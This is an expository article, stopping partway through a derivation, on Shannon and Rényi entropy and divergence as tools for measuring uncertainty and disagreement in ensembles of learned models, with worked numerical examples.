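# Rényi entropy and divergence as measures of uncertainty in learned models

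## How a model's uncertainty is measured with Shannon entropy

Rényi entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and Rényi divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Each is a family of quantities from information theory, indexed by a number called the order. At order one, they equal the older and better-known Shannon entropy and Kullback-Leibler divergence. Machine learning researchers use both families to measure how uncertain a trained model is about a prediction and how much several trained models disagree. They use order one by default and usually judge the other orders against it.

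### Predictions as probability distributions

Many learned models output a predictive distribution, which is the probabilities, or for a continuous quantity the density, that the model assigns to the possible outcomes for a given input. Given a photograph, a classifier might assign probability 0.7 to "cat", 0.2 to "dog" and 0.1 to "fox". This is a categorical distribution, a finite list of probabilities that sum to one. Given the position of a robot arm and a motor command, another model might output a Gaussian, or bell curve, for where the arm will be a moment later. Its mean, say 2 metres, and standard deviation, say 0.1 metres, describe it completely. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a software library and benchmark for uncertainty methods, note that developers can train such models with proper scoring rules, which are loss functions that are lowest, on average, when the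 model's probabilities match the true ones.

A model's prediction can be spread out for two different reasons. The outcome itself may be random, as in coin flipping, which Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021) use as the prototype in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*. This uncertainty is called aleatoric, and more data would not reduce it, because even someone who knew the coin's exact probabilities could not predict the next toss. The model may also have learned too little about similar inputs. This uncertainty is called epistemic, and more data could remove it. A developer with a limited budget for labelling new examples wants the ones with high epistemic uncertainty, because the model learns nothing from labels for fair coin flips.

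In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as aleatoric under one choice of model and input features and as epistemic under another. For example, a coin toss is random to a model that receives only the date of the toss. If the model also receives slow-motion video of the thumb, it could learn to predict some of the variation in outcomes.

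### Ensembles as a stand-in for many possible models

A single predictive distribution cannot separate uncertainty due to randomness (aleatoric) from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge (epistemic). A 50/50 forecast for a coin toss looks the same whether it is based on a thousand observed tosses or none. Shaker and Hüllermeier conclude that a learner that commits to a single model represents no epistemic uncertainty.

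The Bayesian remedy is to keep a probability distribution over models. The learner starts with a prior over the candidates, and the training data turn this into a posterior that favours the candidates that fit. If models that all fit well give different predictions for some input, the data have not settled what happens there. But nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a large neural network, so practitioners often use an ensemble in its place, meaning several models trained separately for the same task. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, describe the common recipe. Every member has the same architecture, and only the random starting weights and the order of the training examples differ. The average of the members' predictive distributions is the mixture,

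p̄(y) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y),

where M is the number of members and pₘ(y) is the probability that member m assigns to outcome y.

An ensemble is a rough substitute for the posterior. Each extra member requires another training run, so neural ensembles usually have only five to ten. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, expect such a small sample to miss parts of the space of plausible predictions and to degrade the estimate of epistemic uncertainty most.

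### Entropy and divergence

To compare predictions, researchers need to turn a distribution into a number. Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, asked what a measure of uncertainty over a list of possible events should look like, and set three requirements. The measure should change continuously with the probabilities. When all events are equally likely, it should grow with the number of events. And if someone breaks a choice into two successive choices, the uncertainty of the whole should equal the uncertainty of the first choice plus the weighted average uncertainty of the second. Apart from the choice of unit, only one formula meets all three:

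H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y), summed over the outcomes y.

The term −ln p(y) is the surprise of outcome y, which is zero for a certain outcome and large for an unlikely one. Entropy is the average surprise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. The cat-dog-fox prediction has an entropy of 0.802 nats. Entropy over three outcomes ranges from zero, when one outcome is certain, to ln 3, or 1.099 nats, when all are equally likely.

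Shannon illustrated the third requirement with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, for which the formula gives 1.011 nats. The same choice can be made in two steps. The first is between the most likely outcome and the other two, which is a fair coin flip with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Half the time a second choice follows, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 and an entropy of 0.637 nats. The total is 0.693 + ½ × 0.637, which is again 1.011 nats. Shannon thought the definition was justified mainly by its consequences, not by the uniqueness theorem. But the two-step rule is the property that matters for model uncertainty, because an ensemble's prediction is also a two-step choice, first of a member and then of an outcome.

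For a continuous outcome, an integral replaces the sum, and the result, −∫ p(y) ln p(y) dy, is called the differential entropy. A Gaussian with standard deviation σ has differential entropy ln(σ√(2πe)), whatever its mean. For the robot arm, with σ = 0.1 metres, this is −0.884 nats. The value is negative because zero corresponds to a uniform distribution over one unit of length, and the arm's distribution is more concentrated than that. Differential entropy also depends on the units, so the same prediction expressed in centimetres has an entropy of 3.722 nats. Shannon pointed out that a change of coordinates shifts two entropies by the same amount, leaving their difference unchanged. The usual score for epistemic uncertainty is such a difference, so it does not depend on the units.

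Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two distributions P and Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(y) ln (p(y)/q(y)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) is the average extra surprise from relying on Q when outcomes follow P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. It is not symmetric. If P makes heads certain and Q is a fair coin, D(P‖Q) is 0.693 nats, but D(Q‖P) is infinite because P gives tails zero probability, while tails occurs half the time under Q.

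### Splitting the total into two parts

The standard measure of total uncertainty is the entropy of the mixture, H(p̄). Researchers measure the aleatoric part as the average of the members' own entropies, on the argument that fixing a single model removes doubt about which model is right and leaves only the randomness that model predicts. The epistemic part is the total minus the aleatoric part.

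By the definition of the mixture, its entropy is

H(p̄) = −Σ p̄(y) ln p̄(y) = −(1/M) Σₘ Σ pₘ(y) ln p̄(y).

The only change in the second form is that the average over members replaces the first p̄(y). The average entropy of the members is −(1/M) Σₘ Σ pₘ(y) ln pₘ(y). Both expressions weight a logarithm by the same pₘ(y), so they subtract term by term:

H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) = (1/M) Σₘ Σ pₘ(y) ln (pₘ(y)/p̄(y)) = (1/M) Σₘ D(pₘ‖p̄).

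The left-hand side is the Jensen-Shannon divergence of the ensemble, and the right-hand side is the members' average Kullback-Leibler divergence to the mixture. The entropy of the mixture is the average entropy of the members plus their Jensen-Shannon divergence. This disagreement term is never negative, because Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when all members give the same prediction. The same steps work for densities, with integrals in place of sums.

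The disagreement term is also the mutual information between the outcome and the model. Pick a member at random, each with probability 1/M, and draw an outcome from its predictive distribution. The joint probability of member m and outcome y is pₘ(y)/M. If the two were independent it would be p̄(y)/M. Mutual information is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the joint distribution to the independent one:

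Σₘ Σ (pₘ(y)/M) ln ((pₘ(y)/M) / (p̄(y)/M)).

The factors 1/M inside the logarithm cancel, which leaves the same sum as before. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is therefore the average amount by which knowing the right member would reduce uncertainty about the outcome. Mutual information is symmetric, so the divergence is also the average amount by which knowing the outcome would reduce uncertainty about the member. The score therefore cannot exceed ln M, which is 1.609 nats for five members.

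A coin flip predicted by two models illustrates how total uncertainty splits into aleatoric uncertainty and disagreement. If both models give heads a probability of 0.5, their mixture is also 50/50, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each model's entropy is also 0.693, so the disagreement is zero and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one model is certain of heads and the other is certain of tails, the mixture is still 50/50 with an entropy of 0.693, but each model has zero entropy, so all the uncertainty is disagreement. This matches each model's Kullback-Leibler divergence to the mixture, ln(1/0.5) = 0.693. If the models give heads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the total uncertainty divides into an average entropy of 0.325 and a disagreement of 0.368.

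In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues turned this contrast into a rule for choosing training examples. Their method looks for inputs where the mixture is uncertain but the individual models are confident, which is where a new label should, on average, give the most information about the model. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues applied the split to neural networks that predict continuous outcomes. In one test they trained a network on 750 points from a noisy curve, with plenty of data at the centre and the edges and little in between. Mutual information identified the gaps, but total entropy did not. They then used each score to select new training data over 150 rounds. Mutual information gave the better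 test log-likelihood on the curve (−1.79 against −1.92, where higher is better) and on a simulated control task (1.18 against 0.57). On a third problem, where total and epistemic uncertainty rose together, the two scores did about equally well. These results match what the coin examples suggest, but they come from toy problems and small networks, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about larger systems.

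Variance can also be used to split uncertainty for continuous outcomes, because the variance of the mixture is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. This split is easier to compute than the entropy split, but it doesn't account for the shape of the predictions. Suppose one member puts probability 1/2 on each of −1 and +1, while another puts 3/4 on 0 and 1/8 on each of −2 and +2. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the variance split gives zero epistemic uncertainty. But the two members assign probability to entirely different outcomes, and their Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.693 nats, the maximum for two members. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) presents the entropy split alongside the variance split to catch disagreement about where the peaks of a distribution lie.

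### The default, and two reasons to look beyond it

The Shannon split remains the usual choice. Gillis and Trappenberg call it standard for selecting training examples, deciding when a model should abstain, and flagging inputs unlike the training data. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) starts from this "standard decomposition" and divides the epistemic part among the classes. *JUCAL* (2026), on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, and *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) use the same subtraction. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) applies the split to language tasks with ambiguous data. The review *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) adopts it for classification but prefers variance for regression.

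The benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, which compares many ways of representing and scoring uncertainty, gives some idea of when separating the two kinds is useful. On image classification, an ensemble clearly beat a single model at detecting pictures from unrelated datasets, which they scored by epistemic uncertainty. The single model was highly competitive at abstaining on likely errors, which they scored by total uncertainty. Mutual information is widely used to measure ignorance, but Wimmer and colleagues, who accept the algebra, argue that it is often the wrong measure.

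Some people turn to Rényi's measures because Shannon entropy can be hard to compute. For categorical predictions, splitting an ensemble's total uncertainty into the members' average entropy and their disagreement takes a few lines of arithmetic. When the members output Gaussians, their average entropy is just as easy to compute, but the entropy of the mixture has no closed formula because the logarithm of a sum of Gaussian densities does not simplify. Depeweg and colleagues, whose networks produced more complicated distributions, estimated the entropies from random samples using distances between neighbouring points, and warned that this is difficult in high dimensions.

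The second complaint is that Shannon entropy fixes how much rare outcomes count. If a prediction gives one outcome a probability of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over a thousand others, its entropy is 1.016 nats, and 0.921 of that comes from the thousand unlikely outcomes. That may be the right emphasis, or even too little, for an engineer worried about unlikely accidents, but it is probably too much for someone who only wants to know whether the top answer is safe to use. Rényi entropy has a parameter, its order, that adjusts this balance, while Shannon entropy has none.

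## Rényi entropy and Rényi divergence: definitions and the role of the order

Shannon's two-step rule leaves only one possible formula for entropy. In *On Measures of Entropy and Information*, Alfréd Rényi (1961) loosened that rule to see which other formulas become possible. He still required the uncertainties of independent events to add up, but he allowed a different kind of average in place of Shannon's. The result is a family of entropies with one free parameter, the order, and a matching family of divergences.

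### Additivity and the choice of average

A fair coin toss has an entropy of ln 2 and a fair die roll has an entropy of ln 6. Together they have 12 equally likely results, with an entropy of ln 12, which is ln 2 + ln 6. Shannon entropy has this property, called additivity, for all independent events because it follows from the two-step rule. Rényi pointed out that additivity is a much weaker requirement than the two-step rule, and that many other formulas are also additive.

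To narrow them down, he treated entropy as an average. Shannon entropy is the arithmetic mean of the surprises −ln p(y), each weighted by its probability p(y). A more general mean applies some steadily rising or falling function g to each number, takes the weighted arithmetic mean of the results, and then undoes g:

g⁻¹(Σ p(y) g(−ln p(y))).

With g(x) = x this is the arithmetic mean. With g(x) = x² it is the quadratic mean, which gives large numbers more influence.

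Additivity rules out most choices of g. If every outcome is paired with the same independent event, whose surprise is 1 nat, every surprise rises by 1, so the average must also rise by 1. The arithmetic mean does, but the quadratic mean can rise by less. For example, the quadratic mean of 0 and 2 is 1.414, while that of 1 and 3 is 2.236, a rise of only 0.822. The exponential function g(x) = e^((1−α)x) also works, because adding 1 to every x multiplies every term by the same factor, and applying the inverse of g turns that factor back into an added 1. Rényi proved, for the divergence version of the problem, that only linear and exponential functions work.

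His postulates for entropy were otherwise mild. The order in which someone lists the outcomes should not matter, the measure should change continuously, an event of probability 1/2 should have an entropy of one bit, and independent entropies should add. The last postulate was that the entropy of a whole is a mean of the entropies of its parts. To state it simply, Rényi allowed "incomplete" distributions, whose probabilities sum to less than one, and interpreted them as experiments whose result is only sometimes observable. A single outcome of probability p then counts as a distribution with entropy −ln p, and any distribution is a union of such outcomes. If the mean is arithmetic, only Shannon entropy satisfies the postulates. If it is exponential, the term inside the sum becomes p(y) × p(y)^(α−1), or p(y)^α, and the result is the Rényi entropy of order α:

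H_α(p) = (1/(1−α)) ln Σ p(y)^α, for α > 0 and α ≠ 1.

The formula is 0/0 at α = 1, but it approaches Shannon entropy as α approaches 1, so Shannon entropy is treated as the order-one case. *Thermodynamics of exponential Kolmogorov-Nagumo averages* (2023) derives Rényi entropy as an exponential mean of the surprises. Rényi entropy is additive for independent events because the sum over pairs is the product of the two separate sums, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

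The two-step rule does not generally hold for Rényi entropy. Shannon's example, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, has an order-two entropy of −ln(1/4 + 1/9 + 1/36), or 0.944 nats. In two steps, the fair coin flip contributes 0.693 and the second choice, needed half the time, contributes ½ × 0.588, for a total of 0.987 nats, which is 0.043 higher. An ensemble's prediction is also a two-step choice, first of a member and then of an outcome, so this mismatch makes it harder to split an ensemble's Rényi entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

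### Special orders and the effective number of outcomes

A few orders have simple meanings. The table gives these meanings and the Rényi entropy at each order for the prediction of 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox".

| Order | Formula | Meaning | Entropy (nats) | Effective number, exp(H_α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ln (number of outcomes with p > 0) | how many outcomes are possible | 1.099 | 3.00 |
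| 1 | −Σ p ln p | average surprise (Shannon) | 0.802 | 2.23 |
| 2 | −ln Σ p² | chance that two independent draws match | 0.616 | 1.85 |
| ∞ | −ln (largest p) | probability of the likeliest outcome | 0.357 | 1.43 |

Two independent draws both give "cat" with probability 0.49, "dog" with probability 0.04, and "fox" with probability 0.01. They therefore match with probability 0.54, and the Rényi entropy of order two is −ln 0.54 ≈ 0.616. The entropy of order infinity, which cryptographers call min-entropy, depends only on the probability of the most likely answer.

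The last column gives exp(H_α), the number of equally likely outcomes that would have the same entropy as the prediction. This follows because, if n outcomes are equally likely, Σ p^α is n × n^(−α), so H_α is ln n at every order and exp(H_α) is n. Ecologists use these effective numbers to measure how many species a habitat has, with low orders giving rare species more weight. The animal prediction is as uncertain as a choice among 2.23 equally likely animals by the Shannon measure, but only 1.85 by the order-two measure.

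Averages give another way to see why H_α never rises as α rises. When an outcome is drawn from the prediction, the probability that the prediction gave it is itself random. For the animal prediction, this probability is 0.7 with probability 0.7, 0.2 with probability 0.2 and 0.1 with probability 0.1. The reciprocal of the effective number, exp(−H_α), is the power mean of this probability with exponent α − 1. It is the harmonic mean, 0.333, at order zero, the geometric mean, 0.449, at order one, the arithmetic mean, 0.540, at order two, and the maximum, 0.7, at order infinity. A power mean never falls as its exponent rises, so the entropy never rises. The entropy stays constant only when all the possible outcomes are equally likely.

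For a continuous outcome with density p(y), an integral replaces the sum, which gives the differential Rényi entropy, (1/(1−α)) ln ∫ p(y)^α dy. Like Shannon's version, it can be negative and depends on the units of y, but the difference between two such entropies of the same order does not depend on the units. Lower orders give more weight to the tails of a density. The Cauchy distribution, with density 1/(π(1+y²)), is bell-shaped but has much heavier tails than a normal distribution. Its entropy is 1.838 nats at order two and 2.531 at order one, but it is infinite at order 1/2 and below.

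### Rare outcomes

The main practical difference between the orders is how much rare outcomes influence the result. For example, a prediction might give one answer a probability of 0.9 and split the remaining 0.1 equally among K others. As K grows, the same 10% chance of being wrong spreads over more alternatives.

| K | Order 0 | Order 1/2 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
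| 10 | 2.398 | 1.334 | 0.555 | 0.209 | 0.105 |
| 100 | 4.615 | 2.827 | 0.786 | 0.211 | 0.105 |
| 1,000 | 6.909 | 4.786 | 1.016 | 0.211 | 0.105 |

Shannon entropy nearly doubles between the first row and the last. It equals 0.325 + 0.1 ln K, so each tenfold increase in K adds 0.230 nats, without limit. The order-two entropy is −ln(0.81 + 0.01/K), which cannot exceed −ln 0.81, or 0.211 nats, because the most likely outcome contributes 0.81 to the sum of squares and the others can only add to it. In general, Σ p² is at least the square of the largest probability, so H_2 is at most twice H_∞. A high order-two entropy, unlike a high Shannon entropy, therefore guarantees that no single answer dominates.

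Whether K should matter depends on what the score is for. If a system will act on the top answer and any other outcome is equally bad, all three predictions are equally risky, and order two or infinity reflects that. If someone has to identify the right answer when the top one is wrong, 1,000 alternatives are much worse than 10, and only the lower orders show the difference. Low orders also depend on probabilities that are hard to learn from data. At K = 1,000 each rare answer has a probability of 0.0001, so a model might never see most of them in training. Order zero is usually useless for neural classifiers because they typically give every class a nonzero probability, which makes the score the logarithm of the number of classes for every input.

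### A meaning from coding

The length of a message gives one way to interpret the order. Suppose someone wants to send outcomes as strings of bits, called codewords, and gives outcome y a codeword of length ℓ(y). Shannon showed that the lowest possible average length is the entropy in bits, which a sender reaches if ℓ(y) = −log₂ p(y). That assumes the cost of a message is proportional to its length. Somazzi, Ferragina and Garlaschelli (2023), in *On nonlinear compression costs*, study costs that grow exponentially instead, as they might with very expensive equipment for encoding. The quantity to minimise becomes the exponential average

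L(t) = (1/t) log₂ Σ p(y) 2^(t ℓ(y)),

where a positive t penalises long codewords and t near zero gives back the ordinary average. This is the same kind of mean that Rényi used, and additivity singles it out here too, since the average length for two independent messages should be the sum of their average lengths. The information theorist L. L. Campbell proved that L(t) is never lower than the Rényi entropy of order 1/(1+t), in bits.

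For four messages with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, Shannon's codewords have lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits and average 1.75 bits, the Shannon entropy. If each extra bit doubles the penalty, then t = 1 and the exponential average of the same code is 2 bits. Campbell's optimal lengths are found by rescaling the values p(y)^(1/2) to sum to one and then taking −log₂ of each, which gives 1.44, 1.94, 2.44 and 2.44 bits. These lengths lower the exponential average to 1.87 bits, the order-1/2 Rényi entropy. The most likely message gets a longer codeword so that the less likely ones can have shorter ones, and the ordinary average rises slightly to 1.81 bits.

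A single codeword cannot be 1.44 bits long, but *Are Guessing, Source Coding, and Tasks Partitioning Birds of a Feather?* (2020) reports that Campbell also showed that coding long sequences together can reach the bound. Somazzi and colleagues built such a coder by adapting arithmetic coding, a standard compression method that turns a whole string into one number. For M independent symbols, its cost is less than 2 bits above M times the Rényi entropy. In a simulation with 50-symbol strings and t = 0.8, the cost was lowest when they tuned the coder to order 0.556, which is 1/(1+0.8). Their coder also had a lower cost than the standard coder on a sample of Wikipedia text, although the theorem assumes independent symbols and the letters of real text are not independent.

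In coding, orders below one suit a penalty that grows steeply with surprise, as when a long message might overflow a buffer. Orders above one correspond to t between −1 and 0, where each extra bit matters less than the last, and order two corresponds to t = −1/2. Somazzi and colleagues link negative t to maximising the chance that a message arrives within a single brief window. Anyone who knew how the penalty for surprise grows could use this theorem to choose an order. Users of learned models rarely know that, and they often choose order two because it gives an exact formula for mixtures of Gaussians.

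### Rényi divergence

The same change of average turns Kullback-Leibler divergence into Rényi divergence. Kullback-Leibler divergence is the arithmetic mean, under P, of the extra surprise ln(p(y)/q(y)) from relying on Q. With an exponential mean in its place, the result is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α−1)) ln Σ p(y)^α q(y)^(1−α).

For densities, an integral replaces the sum. The exponential of D_α is a power mean of the ratio p(y)/q(y), so D_α never falls as the order rises. D_α is never negative, and at any order above zero it equals zero only when P and Q are the same.

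van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, collect and prove the main properties. One is the link between the two families. If U is the uniform distribution over n outcomes, then

H_α(P) = ln n − D_α(P‖U).

For the animal prediction at order two, D_2(P‖U) is ln(3 × 0.54), or 0.482 nats, and 1.099 − 0.482 gives the 0.616 in the table. Entropy is therefore the amount by which a prediction's divergence from uniform falls short of the maximum, ln n, which a fully certain prediction reaches. *A geometric way to find the measures of uncertainty from statistical divergences* (Sharma and Sazim, 2021) defines uncertainty as this difference and recovers Rényi entropy. Because ln n doesn't depend on the order, entropy falls with the order as divergence rises.

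Several orders match older measures of distance:

- At order 1/2, D_α is −2 ln Σ √(p(y)q(y)). It is the only order at which swapping P and Q never changes the result. It equals −2 ln(1 − Hel²/2), where Hel² = Σ (√p(y) − √q(y))² is the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure in statistics.
- At order one it is Kullback-Leibler divergence.
- At order two it is ln(1 + χ²), where χ² = Σ (p(y) − q(y))²/q(y) is the chi-squared divergence. The division by q(y) makes it large when P gives a sizeable probability to something that Q considers very unlikely.
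- At order infinity it is the logarithm of the largest ratio p(y)/q(y). In coding this is the worst-case regret, the largest number of extra nats that a sender can waste on one message by using a code designed for Q when P is true.

Rényi thought the choice of order could be a matter of convenience. In the same paper he used divergence to prove that a Markov chain, a simple kind of random process, settles into a steady state. Any positive order would have worked in that proof, but he noted that in other cases order two is easier to handle than order one.

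For orders between zero and one, swapping the two distributions is equivalent to changing the order, up to a factor. This is skew symmetry:

D_α(P‖Q) = (α/(1−α)) D_{1−α}(Q‖P).

For example, D_0.9(P‖Q) is nine times D_0.1(Q‖P). Orders below 1/2 therefore add no information to orders between 1/2 and 1 if the divergence is computed in both directions. The divergences of any two orders between 0 and 1 are also within a constant factor of each other, so if one shrinks to zero, all of them do.

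Rényi divergence also obeys the data processing inequality at every order: processing the outcomes in the same way under both distributions, such as by merging categories or adding noise, can never increase the divergence between them. If one model gives cat, dog and fox probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, their divergence is 0.069 nats at order one and 0.140 at order two. After dog and fox are merged into "not a cat", both models predict 0.7 and 0.3, so the divergence is zero at every order. For continuous outcomes, sorting the predictions into bins can likewise hide some of the disagreement, but with fine enough bins the binned divergence gets arbitrarily close to the full one.

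Rényi divergence, by contrast, is jointly convex only for orders up to one. At these orders, if two pairs of distributions are averaged, first with first and second with second, the divergence between the averages is at most the average of the two divergences. Above one this inequality can fail, although it still holds when the first distribution is fixed and only the second distributions are averaged. Because entropy is linked to divergence, the entropy of a mixture is never lower than the average entropy of its members for orders up to one. Above one it can be lower, so an ensemble score defined as the mixture's entropy minus its members' average entropy can be negative.

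### When the divergence is infinite

At orders of one and above, the divergence is infinite if Q gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under P. Below order one, it is infinite only when P and Q have no possible outcome in common. For example, if P is a fair coin and Q always gives heads, D_α(P‖Q) is infinite at every order from one upwards but 0.693 nats at order 1/2.

For continuous outcomes, the Rényi divergence can be infinite at every order above one even when both densities are positive everywhere and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is small. Suppose P has density e^(−2|y|) and Q is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from P to Q is only 0.169 nats. But P's tails fall off exponentially and Q's fall off faster, so the ratio p(y)/q(y) grows without limit far from the centre. For any α above one, D_α(P‖Q) depends on the average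 of (p(y)/q(y))^(α−1) under P. That power of the ratio grows faster than p(y) shrinks, so the average and the divergence are both infinite. An estimate from a modest number of samples would still be finite, because few samples fall far enough into the tails to reveal the problem.

The Rényi divergence of an ensemble member from the ensemble's mixture is always finite. Each of the M members makes up a fraction 1/M of the mixture, so the ratio of its probability to the mixture's is at most M. The divergence is therefore at most ln M at any order.

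### A rare event under two models

Suppose one model gives a robot a 1% chance of a collision on each run, and another gives it a 0.01% chance. As distributions over "no collision" and "collision", these are P = (0.99, 0.01) and Q = (0.9999, 0.0001). The models give "no collision" nearly the same probability, but their probabilities of a collision differ by a factor of 100.

Suppose p gives a collision probability 0.01 and q gives it 0.0001, with a safe run as the only other outcome. At order 1/2, the sum of √(p(y)q(y)) is 0.9949 for a safe run plus 0.0010 for a collision, and the divergence is 0.008 nats. At order one, safe runs contribute −0.010 and the collision contributes 0.01 × ln 100, or 0.046, for a total of 0.036. At order two, the sum of p(y)²/q(y) is 0.99²/0.9999 + 0.01²/0.0001, or 0.980 + 1. The collision now accounts for slightly more than half of the sum, and the divergence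 is ln 1.980, or 0.683. At order infinity, the divergence is the log of the largest ratio p(y)/q(y), which is ln 100, or 4.605.

The table compares this with the reverse direction and with a more ordinary disagreement, in which two models assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to heads.

| Comparison | Order 1/2 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% collision model from 0.01% model | 0.008 | 0.036 | 0.683 | 4.605 |
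| 0.01% collision model from 1% model | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 coin from 0.4 coin | 0.041 | 0.081 | 0.154 | 0.405 |

The two coin models disagree more than the two collision models at orders 1/2 and one, but less at orders two and infinity. A robot that looks for situations where its models disagree would therefore seek out different situations depending on the order. The direction of the divergence matters as much as the order. If P is the model with the lower collision risk, even order infinity gives only 0.010 nats, because no outcome is much more likely under P than under the other model. A high order gives a large divergence for a rare danger only if P is the model with the higher risk.

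None of these numbers is the correct amount of disagreement in general, but there is a definite answer to how quickly an engineer can tell from independent runs which model is right. The best test's probability of error falls roughly as e^(−Cn), where n is the number of runs. The rate C, called the Chernoff information, is the largest value of (1−α)D_α(P‖Q) over orders α between zero and one. For the collision models, C is 0.0046 nats per run, reached at an order of about 0.67. If both models were equally plausible at the start, 1,000 runs would be enough to bring the chance of error below 1%. An order above one gives a much larger divergence, but that does not mean the engineer can tell the models apart any sooner.

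Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, compare sources of evidence about a yes-or-no question. They prove that, apart from certain borderline cases, a large sample from one source is at least as useful for every decision as an equally large sample from another exactly when the first source has a higher Rényi divergence between "yes" and "no" at every order and in both directions. In one example, the first source is a number s between 0 and 1, which is uniform if the answer is no and has density 1/2 + s if the answer is yes. The second is a coin that is fair if the answer is no and lands heads with probability 0.63 if it is yes. If yes and no are equally likely and there is only one observation, the coin allows a slightly better guess, right 56.5% of the time against 56.25%. But the number has the higher Rényi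 divergence at every order and in both directions, so it is at least as useful in large samples. Comparing the sources at a single order is not enough to establish this, because one source can have the higher divergence at some orders and the lower at others.

They also answer Rényi's original question more completely, by showing that every divergence that is additive, satisfies the data-processing inequality, and meets a mild finiteness condition is a weighted combination of Rényi divergences. Unlike Rényi's theorem, theirs does not assume a particular kind of average. Someone who wants these properties can therefore choose only which orders to use and how to weight them.

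### Nearly identical predictions

When two distributions are very close, the choice of order hardly matters. Write each q(y) as p(y)(1 + ε(y)), where every ε(y) is small. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so the weighted average Σ p(y)ε(y) is zero. The sum in the definition of D_α is then Σ p(y)(1 + ε(y))^(1−α), and expanding the power to second order gives

1 − (α(1−α)/2) Σ p(y)ε(y)².

Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 leaves

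D_α(P‖Q) ≈ (α/2) Σ p(y)ε(y)².

When a model varies smoothly with a parameter θ, the Rényi divergence of order α between its distributions at two nearby values of θ is approximately α/2 times the squared change in θ times the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to θ. For such small changes, the order affects the divergence only as a constant factor. Van Erven and Harremoës give this limit for every positive finite order, though they know of no source that spells out the exact conditions for it.

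If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin with a 0.51 chance of heads, the divergence is 0.0001 nats at order 1/2, 0.0002 at order 1 and 0.0004 at order 2, in proportion to the order as in the formula. If all the models in an ensemble were this close on every input, switching from order 1 to order 2 would double every score but leave the ranking of inputs unchanged, so an engineer would choose the same inputs to explore or label. The approximation breaks down at very high orders because it grows without limit, while the actual divergence approaches 0.020 nats.

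The relative difference between the probabilities, ε(y), has to be small; a small absolute difference is not enough. The two collision probabilities are about one percentage point apart, like the two coins' chances of heads, but the larger is 100 times the smaller. Moving from order one to order two in the collision example multiplies the divergence by 19 instead of 2. The order therefore matters most for ensembles whose members disagree about unlikely events, or whose predictions barely overlap.

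## Scoring disagreement among several models

Rényi divergence compares two distributions, but an ensemble often has five or ten members, so measuring their disagreement requires a rule that turns all their predictions into one number. At order one the usual rule is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is never negative, is zero only when the members agree, and never exceeds ln M for M members. Merging outcomes never raises it, because it is a Kullback-Leibler divergence between two joint distributions and so satisfies the data processing inequality. The rule can be extended to other orders in several ways, and the best-known extension loses some of these properties.

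### Four scores

The Jensen-Rényi divergence copies the Shannon subtraction with Rényi entropy in place of Shannon entropy:

JR_α = H_α(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H_α(pₘ).

The Jensen-Rényi divergence comes from image processing. Ben Hamza, He and Krim (2001) proposed it for aligning radar images in *An information divergence measure for ISAR image registration*, and He, Ben Hamza and Krim (2003) applied it to image alignment more generally in *A generalized divergence measure for robust image registration*. The task is to find the shift or rotation that lines up two pictures of the same scene. When they line up, a point's brightness in one picture is a good guide to its brightness in the other. Each brightness level in the first picture then has a very different distribution of brightness in the second, so maximizing the divergence among those distributions tends to find the match. The bibliography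 of *Nonextensive Generalizations of the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) also lists uses in image segmentation and in sorting documents without labels. With an ensemble, the members' predictive distributions take the place of the brightness distributions.

The average pairwise divergence compares every member with every other:

(1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ D_α(pᵢ‖pⱼ).

The average divergence to the mixture compares each member with the ensemble's joint prediction:

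(1/M) Σₘ D_α(pₘ‖p̄).

Sibson information, which Robin Sibson introduced in 1969 as the "information radius", generalises mutual information. Mutual information compares the joint distribution of member and outcome, pₘ(y)/M, with the independent distribution p̄(y)/M. Sibson information is the smallest Rényi divergence between the joint distribution and Q(y)/M over all outcome distributions Q. Ho and Verdú (2015) call it α-mutual information in *Convexity/Concavity of Renyi Entropy and α-Mutual Information* and give both this definition and a closed formula.

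The formula takes three steps. Let g(y) = [(1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y)^α]^(1/α), which is a power mean of the members' probabilities for y. The divergence for a given Q is then

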